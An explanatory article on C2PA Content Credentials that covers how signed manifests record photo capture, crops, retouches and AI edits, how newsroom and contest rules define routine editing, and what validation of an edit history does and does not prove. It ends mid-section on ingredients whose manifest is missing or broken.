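# Content Credentials and the Routine Editing of Real Photographs

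## What are Content Credentials, and which photo edits count as routine?

Content Credentials are digitally signed records, attached to photographs and other media files, that list where a file came from and what people or programs have done to it since. This recorded history is called the file's provenance. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, writes the underlying technical standard, which is also commonly called C2PA. Provenance is useful for news photographs because hardly any are published exactly as they left the camera. Someone crops the picture, brightens the shadows, or removes a speck of sensor dust from the sky. A record of those edits could let a reader see each one, and also see that nobody had added a second plume of smoke.

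### The coalition and its standard

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic announced the coalition on February 22, 2021, according to C2PA's list of press releases. It is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards. Part of the groundwork came from a Microsoft research team that had prototyped a way to certify news reports and videos, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recount in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*. Adobe had started the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, and both bodies still exist. C2PA writes the standard, and the Initiative promotes it and builds tools for it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* by IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body.

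Since 2021, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe and Sony have joined Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic on C2PA's steering committee, according to IPTC's list of July 2026. Arm and Intel are no longer on the list. C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok joined later that month. Makers of cameras, editing software, image generators and social networks therefore write the rules together.

C2PA finished version 1.0 of its specification in December 2021. Its dates for version 2.3 are inconsistent. C2PA (2026) put January 5, 2026 on the title page of the *Technical Specification* but December 2025 in the version history, and C2PA (2026) announced the version publicly on February 9. Version 2.4 has since replaced it. IPTC was linking to 2.4 as the technical specification by July 8, 2026, and C2PA had mentioned no newer version in its press releases by the end of that month.

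### One photo, straight from the camera

The records rely on three standard cryptographic tools: hashes, digital signatures and certificates. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, a file that differs by a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given string. A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that the signed data has not changed since. A certificate is a small file in which a certificate authority vouches, with its own signature, that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to connect securely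 to a bank, which *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025), a white paper answering common questions about the standard, cites as a precedent.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, a case close to an example in the C2PA specification. The camera first writes a set of assertions, each a single statement about the picture. One holds details of the camera and its GPS position, another a thumbnail, and another a hash of the image, which C2PA calls a hard binding because it ties the record to this exact file. The camera must also include an actions assertion, which for a new photo contains the entry "created" and a code for whether a camera or an AI model produced the content.

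The camera then creates a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file. Strictly speaking, one manifest is one Content Credential. C2PA calls the camera in this role a claim generator. The term also covers an editing program or online service that writes a manifest later, and each edit in such a program can add a new manifest on top of the old one.

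A validator is software that checks a file's manifests and reports the result. When a newspaper's picture editor opens the flood photo in one, the validator recomputes the hashes and tests the signature. If someone has altered a pixel since the photo was signed, the image hash no longer matches. If someone has changed the GPS position, that assertion no longer matches the claim, and rewriting the claim to hide the change would require the camera's private key to sign it again. The validator can therefore detect tampering, but only in the parts of the file that the hashes cover. Since version 2.2, the image hash may leave out a file's ordinary metadata fields, in which case a caption typed there can change without causing a mismatch.

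A certificate is only as trustworthy as the authority that issued it, so C2PA keeps a Trust List of the authorities whose certificates validators should accept for signing. C2PA introduced the list with version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024 and now runs it through a Conformance Program, in which makers of cameras and software submit evidence that their products follow the specification and meet security requirements. An interim list preceded the Trust List, and Quinn (2025), in slides for IPTC, gave January 1, 2026 as the date C2PA would freeze it.

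Version 2.0 also requires the signer to be a piece of hardware or software, so the signature on the flood photo identifies the camera, not the photographer. A newsroom that wants its name in the record has to add a separate identity assertion, which a different group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, has specified.

### Provenance and truth

If the validator returns a positive result, the picture editor knows that the flood photo came from a recognised camera and has not changed since. The result does not show whether the street flooded on the date in the caption, a question C2PA deliberately avoids. One of its guiding principles, reprinted near the start of the specification, is that its documents "SHOULD NOT provide value judgments" on whether provenance data is "'good' or 'bad'". They should cover only whether the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from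 tampering. In its plain-language explainer, C2PA says more bluntly that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

A photo with valid Content Credentials can still mislead. If the photographer asks a man to wade back through the water for a better shot, the camera signs the staged picture exactly as it would have signed the unstaged one. Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* (2016) gives the example of an ordinary person leaving a bank, whose picture appears above a caption about customer fraud. The photo is genuine, but the caption gives the reader a false belief. IPTC explains that a validator extracts the information the creator or publisher put in and checks that nobody has tampered with it. It does not look for signs of AI generation in the pixels. For Young and colleagues, whether to believe the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

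People also disagree about how far to trust the record within those limits. C2PA lists photojournalism and courtroom evidence among the needs that motivate the standard. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short white paper by critics of the specifications, based on a longer technical study, calls C2PA a promising idea but concludes that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses, including journalism and legal evidence.

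### What newsrooms and contests allow

The specification does not define a routine edit. Its closest term is "editorial transformation", a change that alters the intent or meaning of the content, and it lists re-encoding and scaling as examples of changes that do not. Photo editors have had more detailed rules for longer. World Press Photo, which runs an annual photojournalism contest, adopted its first rule on manipulation in 2009, according to its *Why manipulation matters*, and the big news agencies have written their own codes. These rules all forbid adding anything to the frame or removing anything from it.

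Beyond that core, the codes differ most on tone. AP's *Telling the Story*, the standards page of the Associated Press, accepts normal toning and colour correction, conversion to grayscale, and dodging and burning, which means lightening or darkening one part of a picture. Reuters is stricter. Its 2016 handbook limits brightness and contrast changes to the two outermost sliders of Photoshop's Levels tool, which must not be used to wipe out detail in the highlights or shadows. Photographers who want to do more have to ask a pictures desk, and dodging and burning are not on the list of permitted edits. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, the rules for the 2026 contest, names no sliders. Entrants may adjust colour and contrast as long as the hues don't diverge from the originals and the changes don't hide anything the camera recorded, and the jury decides whether an entry has crossed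 those limits. AP similarly forbids photographers to darken a background until it disappears, which can remove a bystander as completely as erasing them.

The rules on retouching are less open to dispute. AP and World Press Photo let photographers remove sensor dust and scratches on scanned negatives. Reuters limited the cloning tool, which copies one patch of a picture over another, to removing dust, according to an account of its practice published by CBS News. World Press Photo counts removing shadows, reflected spots of light or marks on a person's body as manipulation. AP does not allow red-eye correction. The Online News Association's *Photos and video* notes that other newsrooms are more relaxed about details unrelated to the news, and that they vary on whether to blur faces. An older AP code, reproduced in CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, banned digitally obscuring anyone's face.

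Reuters and World Press Photo have also enforced their rules differently. In November 2015 Reuters told freelancers to stop sending pictures processed from raw files, the unprocessed sensor data that gives an editor the most latitude, and to send only photos that the camera had first saved as JPEGs. The Baron's *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015) quotes the instruction and a spokesperson's explanation that speed was a motive as well as accuracy. Since 2014 World Press Photo has required the original camera files for entries that reach the second-to-last round, which lets it compare the finished picture with its source manually, after the fact. A chain of manifests would supply that comparison automatically.

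AP's guidelines prohibit altering photos with generative tools, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. World Press Photo disqualifies any entry that uses generative fill, which paints AI-made content into a chosen area. It may allow AI noise reduction, automatic adjustment of levels and colour, and AI selection of an object for local correction, within limits that the organisers and jury determine. It bans enlarging tools such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI because they introduce new information into the image. Noise reduction differs from these tools only in degree, since it also replaces some recorded values with estimates. The photographer Glyn Dewis points out that the contest accepts phone pictures only from the standard mode, which rules out HDR (several exposures merged into one), portrait and panorama modes, and that its rules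 therefore exclude a fair amount of ordinary, honest photography.

All of these codes permit cropping, though a crop can change a picture's meaning more than any slider can. If a photo shows a policeman with a raised baton facing a man with a knife, cropping the right-hand third could remove the knife while leaving every remaining pixel as the camera recorded it. Reuters allows a crop only if it removes no information "with journalistic value", and World Press Photo allows crops that remove "extraneous details". Entrants to the World Press Photo contest may crop out a stray elbow at the edge of the frame but may not clone it out, even where no crop would reach it. In C2PA's vocabulary, cropping out the knife is an editorial transformation and cropping out the elbow is not, although the software performs the same operation both times. A manifest can list the crop, but only a person who has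 seen the wider frame can judge how it changed the story.

Routine edits are crops, moderate changes to tone and colour, dust removal, and the modest AI noise reduction or automatic adjustment that World Press Photo tolerates, provided that the finished picture gives a viewer the same account of the scene as the camera's original. Adding, removing or moving objects is not routine, whether or not AI is used. The line is unclear in places, and reputable newsrooms would draw it slightly differently.

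### The two errors

Routine editing can lead to two opposite mistakes with Content Credentials. One is to mark a real photo as fake. According to IPTC, any change to a signed file invalidates its signature, and the tools cannot tell a malicious change from an innocent one. A picture editor who crops the flood photo in a program that does not support the standard leaves the same broken signature as a forger. A missing record raises a related problem, and the standard's supporters disagree about how to treat it. C2PA advises against drawing conclusions about a file merely because it has no credentials, whereas IPTC hopes that their absence will eventually be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. Under IPTC's approach, a genuine photo that had lost its record would look suspect by default.

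The opposite mistake, often called laundering, is to accept a fake as a real photo because it carries a valid record. Young and colleagues call deliberate attempts to cause either mistake "reversal" attacks, though an honest photographer's work can be mistaken for a fake with no attacker involved. Measures against one error can also increase the other, since a platform that accepts every valid signature will let through more laundered fakes, while one that flags every broken signature and every trace of AI will accuse more honest photographers.

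## How does the specification record a crop, a retouch or an AI edit?

Editing a signed photo, however honestly, breaks its hard binding because the edited file no longer matches the camera's hash. Even saving the photo again as a JPEG with no visible difference breaks it. C2PA intends a hard binding to match one file and nothing derived from it, including a smaller copy of the same picture.

An editing program leaves the camera's manifest unchanged, writes a new one containing a hash of the edited file, and keeps both in what C2PA calls a manifest store. The last manifest in the store is the active manifest, which describes the current file. The file the program started from becomes an ingredient of the new file, and the older manifest stays in the store as that ingredient's record. The store can sit inside the image because the hash skips the bytes the store occupies.

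Signing takes computing time and sometimes a call to an online service, so C2PA advises software makers to write manifests as seldom as possible, at events such as the first capture or an export from an editing program. An editor who moves thirty sliders and then exports the picture should normally produce one new manifest that lists the edits.

### From the camera to the web page

Suppose a camera signs a news photo of 6000 by 4000 pixels. An editor crops it to 4000 by 3000, which discards half of its pixels, and adds a vignette, a gradual darkening towards the corners. The newspaper's publishing system then recompresses the photo for the website without resizing it. If every program supports the standard, the file on the website contains three manifests. Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification includes a similar crop and vignette as an example.

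| | Camera | Picture desk | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | c2pa.created | c2pa.opened | c2pa.opened |
| Ingredient | none | the camera's file, as parentOf | the desk's file, as parentOf |
| Later actions | none | c2pa.cropped, c2pa.filtered | c2pa.transcoded, c2pa.published |
| Hard binding | hash A, of the 6000 × 4000 file | hash B, of the 4000 × 3000 file | hash C, of the re-encoded 4000 × 3000 file |

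Since version 2.1, of September 2024, the first action in every standard manifest must be either c2pa.created or c2pa.opened, and the manifest may contain only one such action. A program writes c2pa.created when it creates the file, and must add a code for the type of source, which for this photo is IPTC's code for a digital capture. It writes c2pa.opened when it starts from an existing file. That action needs no source-type code, but it must point to that file as an ingredient.

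Software has more choice in how it records the later edits. C2PA's example includes an action for the vignette but doesn't name it. The closest match is c2pa.filtered, which covers changes in appearance from filters or styles, but a program that treats a vignette as a change of tone could reasonably record c2pa.adjustedColor.

Hashes link the three manifests. The desk's ingredient assertion contains a hash of the camera's whole manifest and another of the camera's signature. The desk's claim lists a hash of that assertion, and the desk's signature covers the claim. If someone changed the camera's manifest, it would no longer match the hash in the desk's ingredient assertion, and hiding the mismatch would require the desk's private key. The website's manifest protects the desk's manifest in the same way.

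The published file still contains hash A, but nothing in the file matches it any more, so a reader's software can recompute only hash C. Someone who obtains the original can still use hash A. For example, a contest jury could ask the photographer for the camera file, compute its hash and compare it with A to confirm that the published picture's record leads back to this frame.

The original usually isn't passed on with the edited photograph, so the desk's program has to check it on arrival. C2PA requires the program to validate an ingredient that has a manifest and to record the results in the ingredient assertion, including whether the signature verified and the certificate was trusted. Later readers can see those results but can't repeat the check on the original's pixels without the original, which limits what an edit history can prove.

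### Parents, components and inputs

The ingredient in the example is a parent, and C2PA defines two other relationships. An ingredient is parentOf the new file when the new file is an edited version or copy of it. It is componentOf the new file when it is one of several parts, such as a second photo in a montage. It is inputTo the new file when a computation used it to produce or change the file, as an image generator uses a text prompt.

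Each parentOf ingredient comes with a c2pa.opened action and each componentOf ingredient with a c2pa.placed action. An inputTo ingredient requires no action. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper based on version 2.4, explains that such an input is background to the result, not part of it.

The relationship depends on how the editor worked as well as on what the picture shows. If the editor opens the news photo and crops it, the photo is a parent. If the editor creates a blank canvas of 4000 by 3000 pixels and pastes the photo onto it so that the edges fall outside, the resulting pixels can be identical, but the new manifest begins with c2pa.created and lists the photo as a component. Both histories are accurate, but software that checked only the first action would treat the pasted version as a new creation. C2PA is also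 inconsistent about this case. The rule for c2pa.created requires a code for the source even when the canvas is empty, but an example just below it, about a poster made in a phone app, uses c2pa.created without one.

When a program adds an ingredient, it must copy the ingredient's validated manifests into the new file unless a user or a setting prevents it. C2PA advises against removing or replacing a file's whole manifest store, but accepts that there can be reasons to do so. A publisher may want to drop every detail of capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. Readers therefore can't count on finding the full chain. The news photo could legitimately reach the website with only the newspaper's manifest and no record of the camera.

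When ingredients share an ancestor, for example two crops of the same photograph in a montage, each brings its own copy of the camera's manifest. The program compares the copies' identifiers and then their hashes, and if they match it keeps one copy. If the copies differ only because someone removed information from one, as the rules allow, it keeps the removals. If they differ for any other reason, such as tampering, it stores both and gives the one added later a new identifier, so that a damaged record cannot overwrite an intact one.

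The chain also has to cope with programs that don't support the standard at all. Suppose the photographer crops the picture in an old program before sending it to the desk, and the desk's software then signs it. What the chain shows depends on how the old program treated the manifest:

- If it left the camera's manifest in place, the hash no longer matches, and the desk's software records a validation failure. C2PA treats a recorded failure as an explicit statement that somebody acknowledged the error and chose to go ahead.
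- If it discarded the manifest, the desk's software has nothing to validate. A validator then reports the ingredient's provenance as unknown, which, C2PA notes, does not count as a failure.

A program that destroys the record thus triggers a milder warning than one that leaves it in place without updating it, unless the desk's software can recover the lost manifest from a watermark or fingerprint. The crop is missing from the list of actions in both cases. C2PA's plain-language explainer says that the signer of the new manifest "implicitly attests to the crop action", and that readers can still trust the picture on the strength of that signer. This convention is fair for a newspaper whose editors look at what they release, but weak for an app that signs every export automatically without detecting that a crop took place.

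### The vocabulary of edits

Version 2.2 lists 26 current actions, not counting those for fonts, and several are for sound and video. The main ones for photographs are c2pa.cropped, c2pa.adjustedColor for tone and saturation, c2pa.orientation, c2pa.resized, c2pa.drawing for brushes and erasers, c2pa.deleted for deleted areas, and c2pa.addedText for visible text such as captions. If something happened but the program can't specify what, it may write c2pa.unknown. Software makers can also define their own actions, with names like com.fabrikam.gaussianBlur, and explain them in a free-text description.

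C2PA classifies only four of the 26 actions by whether they affect the meaning of the picture. It classes c2pa.edited, a general-purpose action, as editorial. It classes three as non-editorial: c2pa.enhanced, for improvements such as noise reduction and sharpening; c2pa.transcoded, for changes of encoding, including scaling to another resolution; and c2pa.repackaged, for moving the same data into a different container format. It does not classify cropping, changes of tone, filters or deletions.

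The specification sensibly leaves open whether a crop or change of tone is harmless, because software cannot tell a crop that removes a knife from one that removes a stray elbow. A program reading the desk's manifest therefore has no basis in the specification for describing the crop and vignette to a reader as harmless.

The specification has no action for retouching, so it is unclear how a program should record the removal of a speck of sensor dust. It could use c2pa.edited, but that would class as editorial a repair that AP and World Press Photo allow. It could use c2pa.enhanced, which fits the purpose of the repair, but a cloning tool works equally well on dust and on a distant drone, and the program cannot tell which one the editor removed. It could also use c2pa.drawing or c2pa.deleted, which do not indicate whether the change is editorial. The same entry might therefore describe the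 removal of dust from one newspaper's photo and the removal of a person from another's. A description may help, though C2PA's example of one, "Paintbrush tool", identifies the tool and not what the editor painted over.

An action's name also doesn't show how strong the edit was. Programs may attach custom settings, but version 2.2 defines no common field for the strength of a vignette or the position of a slider. A reader could use the record to check whether an edit stayed within Reuters' limits on the Levels tool, for instance, only if the newspaper's software recorded the values and the reader's software could interpret them.

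The specification handles crops better. The ingredient assertion can mark which region of the parent went into the new file, here a 4000 by 3000 pixel rectangle inside the 6000 by 4000 frame. It can also include a thumbnail of the parent. C2PA recommends that a program point to the thumbnail in the ingredient's own manifest, or make one if there is none. A thumbnail of the wide frame might be enough to show the knife that the crop removed, and it is the closest the format comes to showing readers the comparison.

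Apart from the compulsory first entry, the order of the list does not show the order in which the actions happened, according to C2PA. In the example, the order of the edits affects the picture. If the editor applied the vignette first, the darkening fell on the corners of the wide frame, and the crop may have cut most of it away. If the editor cropped first, the corners of the published picture are dark. The same two entries describe both cases. Programs can add a time to each action, which would show the order, but the field is optional and the time comes from the program itself, not from a trusted time-stamping service. Another optional field records whether the program performed an action more than once. Without it, one c2pa.cropped entry could stand for several successive crops.

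The list may also be incomplete. A program can set the field allActionsIncluded to true to indicate that the list contains every action it performed. If the field is missing or false, C2PA allows the reader to assume that there were unlisted edits. If the desk's manifest lists a crop and a vignette but omits the field, it would be valid even if an editor had also cloned out a figure in the background. Setting the field to true solves this only as far as the signer is reliable, because a validator cannot independently check for unlisted edits.

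Later versions of the C2PA specification are stricter about incomplete lists of actions. Version 2.3 recommends that every actions assertion declare whether its list is complete. According to a comment in Google's *actions assertion.proto* (2026), part of the company's open-source code for handling manifests, software must set this field to conform to version 2.4. The value can be false, so a conformant program may still keep an incomplete list if it declares the list incomplete.

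A claim divides its assertions into those the signer created and those it gathered from elsewhere, such as another component in the workflow or something a person typed. C2PA attributes only the created ones to the signer. A list of edits can be in either group. C2PA counts this among the changes in version 2.3, although the text of 2.2 already allows it. If the desk's program gathers its list of edits from a plug-in, the newspaper's software signs a document containing the list, but C2PA does not attribute the list's contents, including any statement that the list is complete, to the signer.

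Version 2.3 also added an action for proportional resizing, which separates plain scaling from c2pa.resized, a name that could also describe stretching a person's figure. It added an action for markup and finer distinctions among watermarking actions. It retired the older formats of the actions and ingredient assertions, so new programs may no longer write them, but validators should still read them. In the oldest format of the actions assertion, a program could use only plain text to describe which part of a picture it had changed.

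### AI edits and the parts of the picture they touched

An AI edit is recorded in the same way as the crop. If the desk's editor uses a generative tool to remove a tree from the background, the program should, according to the white paper, write a new manifest that begins with c2pa.opened, points to the original as parentOf, and then lists an action such as c2pa.edited. At least one of the later actions, or an accompanying ingredient, must include a code from IPTC's vocabulary identifying the source, along with the time and the name of the software. Choosing the code can be difficult, but the design keeps it attached to the edit. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), the post that announced the white paper, presents this as a way for one file to distinguish a human-made original from a later AI-assisted edit. The camera's manifest still describes a digital capture,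 and only the desk's manifest records the use of AI.

An action can also record where in the picture the edit took place, in a field called "changes". For images, the field holds one or more regions, each a rectangle, circle or polygon, measured in pixels or percentages of the frame. C2PA's example is the removal of a tree. The region, described as the place where a tree was, is a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high that starts 320 pixels from the left edge and 85 from the top. On the desk's picture of 4000 by 3000 pixels, that rectangle would cover 161,850 pixels, or about 1.3 per cent of the image. Software could outline it, which would give a reader much more information than a general notice that someone had used AI on the photo.

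Pixel positions become wrong when the picture is resized. If the newspaper's website halved the photo to 2000 by 1500 pixels, the rectangle would have to start at 160 and 42.5 and shrink to 207.5 by 195, and software that used the old numbers would outline the wrong part of the picture. C2PA recommends percentages where someone may later scale or re-encode the file. The same rectangle begins 8 per cent from the left and about 2.8 per cent from the top at any scale. Those percentages would be wrong after another crop, and a program would then need to know where the new frame lay within the old one to place the outline correctly.

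The regions field is also optional. Some tools do not work on clearly bounded areas, and their makers may leave the field out without invalidating the manifest. Without it, the extent of the edit is undefined, so a reader can't infer that the edit was small. In Google's file, the definition of a current action has no field for regions or for the time of the edit, so software that relied on this definition alone would record neither.

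An edit made with an AI tool is not necessarily editorial in the specification's sense. The white paper records the removal of the tree as c2pa.edited, but another of its examples pairs c2pa.enhanced, a non-editorial action, with a code for generative AI. A reader's program that warns about altered meaning therefore has to check the action as well as the code, but the specification does not classify most actions, including crops, as editorial or non-editorial.

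If an editor inserts an AI-made object into the photo, such as a vehicle, the program records c2pa.placed and lists the object as a componentOf ingredient. If the generator supplied a manifest with the object, as many do, the ingredient points to it. If there is no manifest but the editing program knows that the object is AI-made, perhaps because it called the generator itself, it can put the source code directly on the ingredient assertion. A validator rejects an ingredient that has both a manifest reference and a source code of this type, which stops a program from attaching its own label to an ingredient that already has a signed record.

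The program can also record the instructions given to the AI tool. Prompts, reference images and settings such as the random seed each become an inputTo ingredient. This could help an honest editor show that they asked for a scratch to be repaired, for example, and not for a larger crowd. But C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and asks software makers to get the author's consent before embedding them.

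Version 2.4 added an assertion called c2pa.ai-disclosure. The program must state the type of model and may add its name, an identifier and the degree of human oversight, such as "prompt_guided". The assertion must be linked to a particular action or ingredient, so a manifest can tie a named model to the removal of the tree but not to the crop. The white paper that explains this is advisory, and the specification prevails where the two differ.

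### Copies, updates and redactions

The website's manifest in the example records no editing. C2PA calls a file like this a rendition, a version with only non-editorial changes. News sites commonly make several sizes of each photo, and each size needs its own manifest because it has a different hash.

Under C2PA, a manifest's list of actions can indicate that a file is a rendition. If the list contains only c2pa.published, c2pa.transcoded and c2pa.repackaged, the signer is asserting that no editorial change took place between the ingredient and the new file. If there is also a single parentOf ingredient, the signer is asserting that the file came directly from that parent. Read literally, this rule conflicts with the requirement that a manifest with a parentOf ingredient also contain c2pa.opened, so the sensible reading ignores that entry. The three actions also leave out some non-editorial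 changes. For example, a publishing system that sharpens a picture after shrinking it, as is common, should add c2pa.enhanced, which is non-editorial but not one of the three. The result would still fit the definition of a rendition, but its manifest would no longer indicate that it is one.

When only a picture's record needs to change, a program writes an update manifest, which has no hard binding of its own and relies on the hash in the manifest it updates. An update manifest must have exactly one ingredient, the file it updates, with the relationship parentOf. The only actions it may contain are c2pa.opened, c2pa.published, c2pa.redacted and c2pa.edited.metadata. It may not include a thumbnail, because C2PA takes a new thumbnail to imply that the picture has changed. A program may also use an update manifest to add a trusted time-stamp to a photo that the camera signed while offline.

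The most sensitive use of an update manifest is redaction, the removal of an assertion from an earlier manifest. Suppose the photographer took the picture at a source's home, and the metadata in the camera's manifest includes both the GPS position and the camera's model. To remove the position before publication, the newspaper's software either deletes the whole metadata assertion or keeps its labelled container and fills it with zeros. The software also lists the assertion's address in the new claim. C2PA strongly recommends adding a c2pa.redacted action, which must give a reason. The standard reasons include personal information and trade secrets.

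Redaction removes whole assertions, so the camera's model disappears along with the location. If the newspaper wants to keep the model, it adds a new metadata assertion containing only the model to the update manifest. Readers should then treat the model as a statement by the signer of the update, because the camera's signed statement about it is gone.

The camera's signature remains valid after the redaction because it covers the claim, which still lists a hash for the missing assertion. The newer claim records the removal. But the redaction changes the camera's manifest, which no longer matches the hash that the desk stored when it cropped the photo. The current ingredient format therefore also stores a hash of the camera's signature, which the redaction does not change. In the older formats, which 2.3 retired, a redaction of this type causes validation to fail. The address in the newer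 claim includes the removed assertion's label, so a reader can learn that someone removed metadata or a thumbnail, but not what it contained.

The position may also be in the file's ordinary metadata, outside the manifest. C2PA advises including those fields in the hash where possible. If the hash covers them, deleting the position there breaks the hard binding, and the newspaper needs a standard manifest with a new hash instead of an update manifest.

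Programs may not redact two types of assertion: lists of actions, which C2PA considers essential to understanding a file's history, and hard bindings, which validators need to check the file's integrity. The newspaper can hide where the photographer stood, but the rules don't allow it to delete the desk's entry for the crop while keeping the rest of the desk's manifest.

The exemption does not cover thumbnails or ingredient assertions. A publisher may therefore redact the thumbnail of the wide frame, which would have let a reader judge the crop. If a publisher redacts the ingredient assertion in the desk's manifest and nothing else in the file refers to the camera's manifest, the software also has to remove the camera's manifest. The desk's list of edits would still begin with c2pa.opened, but that entry would point to a parent whose record is no longer there. The publisher's claim would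 show that someone had redacted an ingredient.

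## What does a valid edit history prove?

A validator checks three manifests for the published news photo, from the website, the picture desk and the camera. It can verify that the picture has not changed since the website signed it, but not that the desk only cropped it and darkened its corners.

### The checks on the active manifest

These steps come from version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026). C2PA lists the phases of validation in no particular order, but software must check for a time-stamp before evaluating the signer's certificate. For the news photo, it is simplest to start with the signature on the website's manifest, which is the active one.

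The validator uses the public key in the signer's certificate to check the signature against the claim. A successful check shows that the holder of the matching private key signed this exact claim, but not who that holder is.

To decide whether to trust a signature, the validator follows the chain of certificates from the signer's to an authority it already accepts. Its list of accepted authorities must include those on C2PA's Trust List, but may include others. A user can also keep a private "address book" of individual signers, which the validator's maker is not allowed to fill in beforehand. A newspaper's own software could therefore report a small agency's signature as trusted while a reader's software does not. The validator also tries to check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

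Certificates expire, so a validator needs evidence of when a file was signed. A time-stamping authority, an outside service with its own trust list, can sign a statement that a signature existed at a given moment. If the website's certificate runs out in June 2027 and a reader opens the photo in 2030, a time-stamp from March 2026 lets the validator judge the certificate as of March 2026. Without a time-stamp, the validator has to use the current date and rejects the claim, even though nobody has altered the file. The time-stamp proves only that the signature existed by that date, and the picture could be older.

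The validator next recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the hash in the claim. It rejects the claim if a listed assertion is missing or if the manifest contains an unlisted one. It then checks that the assertions have the right form. An ordinary manifest must have exactly one hard binding and at most one parent. The validator also checks that c2pa.opened and c2pa.placed point to the ingredients C2PA requires. C2PA sets similar rules for a few other actions, such as transcoding, redaction and watermarking.

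There is no such rule for c2pa.cropped, c2pa.adjustedColor or c2pa.filtered. The validator confirms that nobody has altered the crop entry in the desk's list of edits since the desk signed it, but it does not check whether anyone cropped the photo.

As its last check on the active manifest, the validator computes a hash from the bytes of the published file and compares it with hash C, the one in the website's manifest. If the two differ, C2PA notes, the validator cannot determine whether someone changed the picture or whether it has found the wrong manifest.

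### Well-formed, valid and trusted

C2PA sorts manifests into three states, and each state includes the requirements of the one before:

- **Well-formed:** the manifest follows the rules of the format, with the right kinds of assertions and properly described ingredients.
- **Valid:** in addition, nobody has changed the manifest since the signer signed it, the signature passes, and the certificate was in date and not revoked.
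- **Trusted:** in addition, the certificate leads back to an authority on the validator's list.

The photo has its own status, separate from its manifest's. It is a "valid asset" if its hard binding matches and its active manifest is valid or trusted. A manifest can therefore be valid even if its signer is on no trust list, which few readers would guess from the word "valid".

The specification is not quite consistent about whether a manifest can be valid without being trusted. Its signature procedure has the validator reject a claim as soon as the certificate chain fails, before testing the signature itself. Read literally, this means that only a trusted manifest can be valid. The source code of the software library *c2pa 0.80.0*, published on docs.rs, follows the more sensible reading and defines a valid set of manifests as one that is well-formed and passes the cryptographic checks. In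 the same code, "invalid" normally means that the manifests break the format's basic rules, but it can also mean that someone has switched validation off.

### Why nobody can recheck the earlier file

After checking the active manifest, the validator works back through the ingredients, from the website's manifest to the desk's and then the camera's. C2PA defines two ways to check each ingredient.

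The quicker way is to hash the ingredient's whole manifest and compare the result with the hash that the next program stored. If they match, the ingredient counts as fully validated, even though the reader's software has not tested the camera's signature and relies on the desk's program to have done so. C2PA describes this method as suitable for a validator that trusts the earlier program's results.

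The other way to check an ingredient is to compare only the hash of its signature, then repeat the checks on the signature, certificate, time-stamp and assertions. A validator has to do this when someone has redacted part of the ingredient's manifest, because the hash of the whole manifest no longer matches. Otherwise it may use either method, so two validators can both report success on the news photo after doing quite different amounts of work.

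Even the slower method leaves out one check because hard bindings, according to C2PA, "cannot be validated for ingredients". Hash A covers the camera's whole file, so it can't be used to verify only the half of the frame that remains after the crop.

The connection between the published picture and the camera's manifest is therefore a statement by the desk's software that the picture came from the camera's file and was edited in the ways listed. If that statement were false, for example if it listed only a crop when the desk had changed more, every check described so far would still succeed. A complete and trusted chain proves that a recognised camera signed a file with hash A, that a recognised program at the desk signed an account of what it did to that file, and that nobody has altered either record without leaving a trace.

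An entry in a valid edit history is stronger evidence than a caption typed by an editor, because the program that made a crop, for example, also wrote and signed the entry for it. To hide a cloned figure, an editor would have to get around the software and couldn't simply leave the edit out. But a program can only record its own operations, and may not be able to record what another company's filter did to the picture.

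### Recorded results and thumbnails

The desk's program checked hash A while it still had the camera's original, and stored the result with the ingredient. A later validator must report any stored result that its own checks did not produce, so a reader in 2030 can learn that hash A matched on the day of the crop. This is useful evidence, but the desk signed both the stored result and the list of edits, so a reader who doubts its account of the crop has the same reason to doubt its account of the hash.

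The desk's program can also give an ingredient its own rating, from one to five. An example in version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (May 2025) gives an ingredient the top rating with the explanation "Content bindings validated".

Thumbnails can provide more independent evidence. If the camera put a thumbnail in its own manifest, the camera's signature covers it, and the desk cannot replace it without breaking that record. A reader can compare it with the published picture and judge whether that picture is plausibly a crop of the original, without relying on the desk. If the camera supplied no thumbnail and the desk's program made one, the reader is relying on the desk again. C2PA's advice to reuse the ingredient's own thumbnail where there is one therefore helps keep this independent evidence, as well as saving space.

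Comparing an edited photograph with the camera's thumbnail is a coarse test. If the thumbnail was 1000 pixels wide, each of its pixels would cover 36 in the original frame, and a drone 30 pixels across would shrink to five. The comparison would reveal a different street or a missing policeman, but probably not a small object cloned out of the sky. The validator confirms that the thumbnail is intact but doesn't make the comparison, so a person or another program has to do it.

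Version 2.3 also allows a file to include an "original preservation image", which could remove much of the difficulty by keeping the original with the edited version. The validator checks this image against a hash in the same manifest, but the listed steps do not require comparing it with the camera's hard binding. That comparison, which would tie the image to the camera's signature, is optional. Including a full-size original would also greatly increase the file size and publish everything the crop removed.

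### When the earlier file had no manifest, or a broken one

An old program may discard the camera's manifest before the photo reaches the desk, or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches the photo. If the camera's manifest is missing, a validator can still report the desk's own manifest as trusted.

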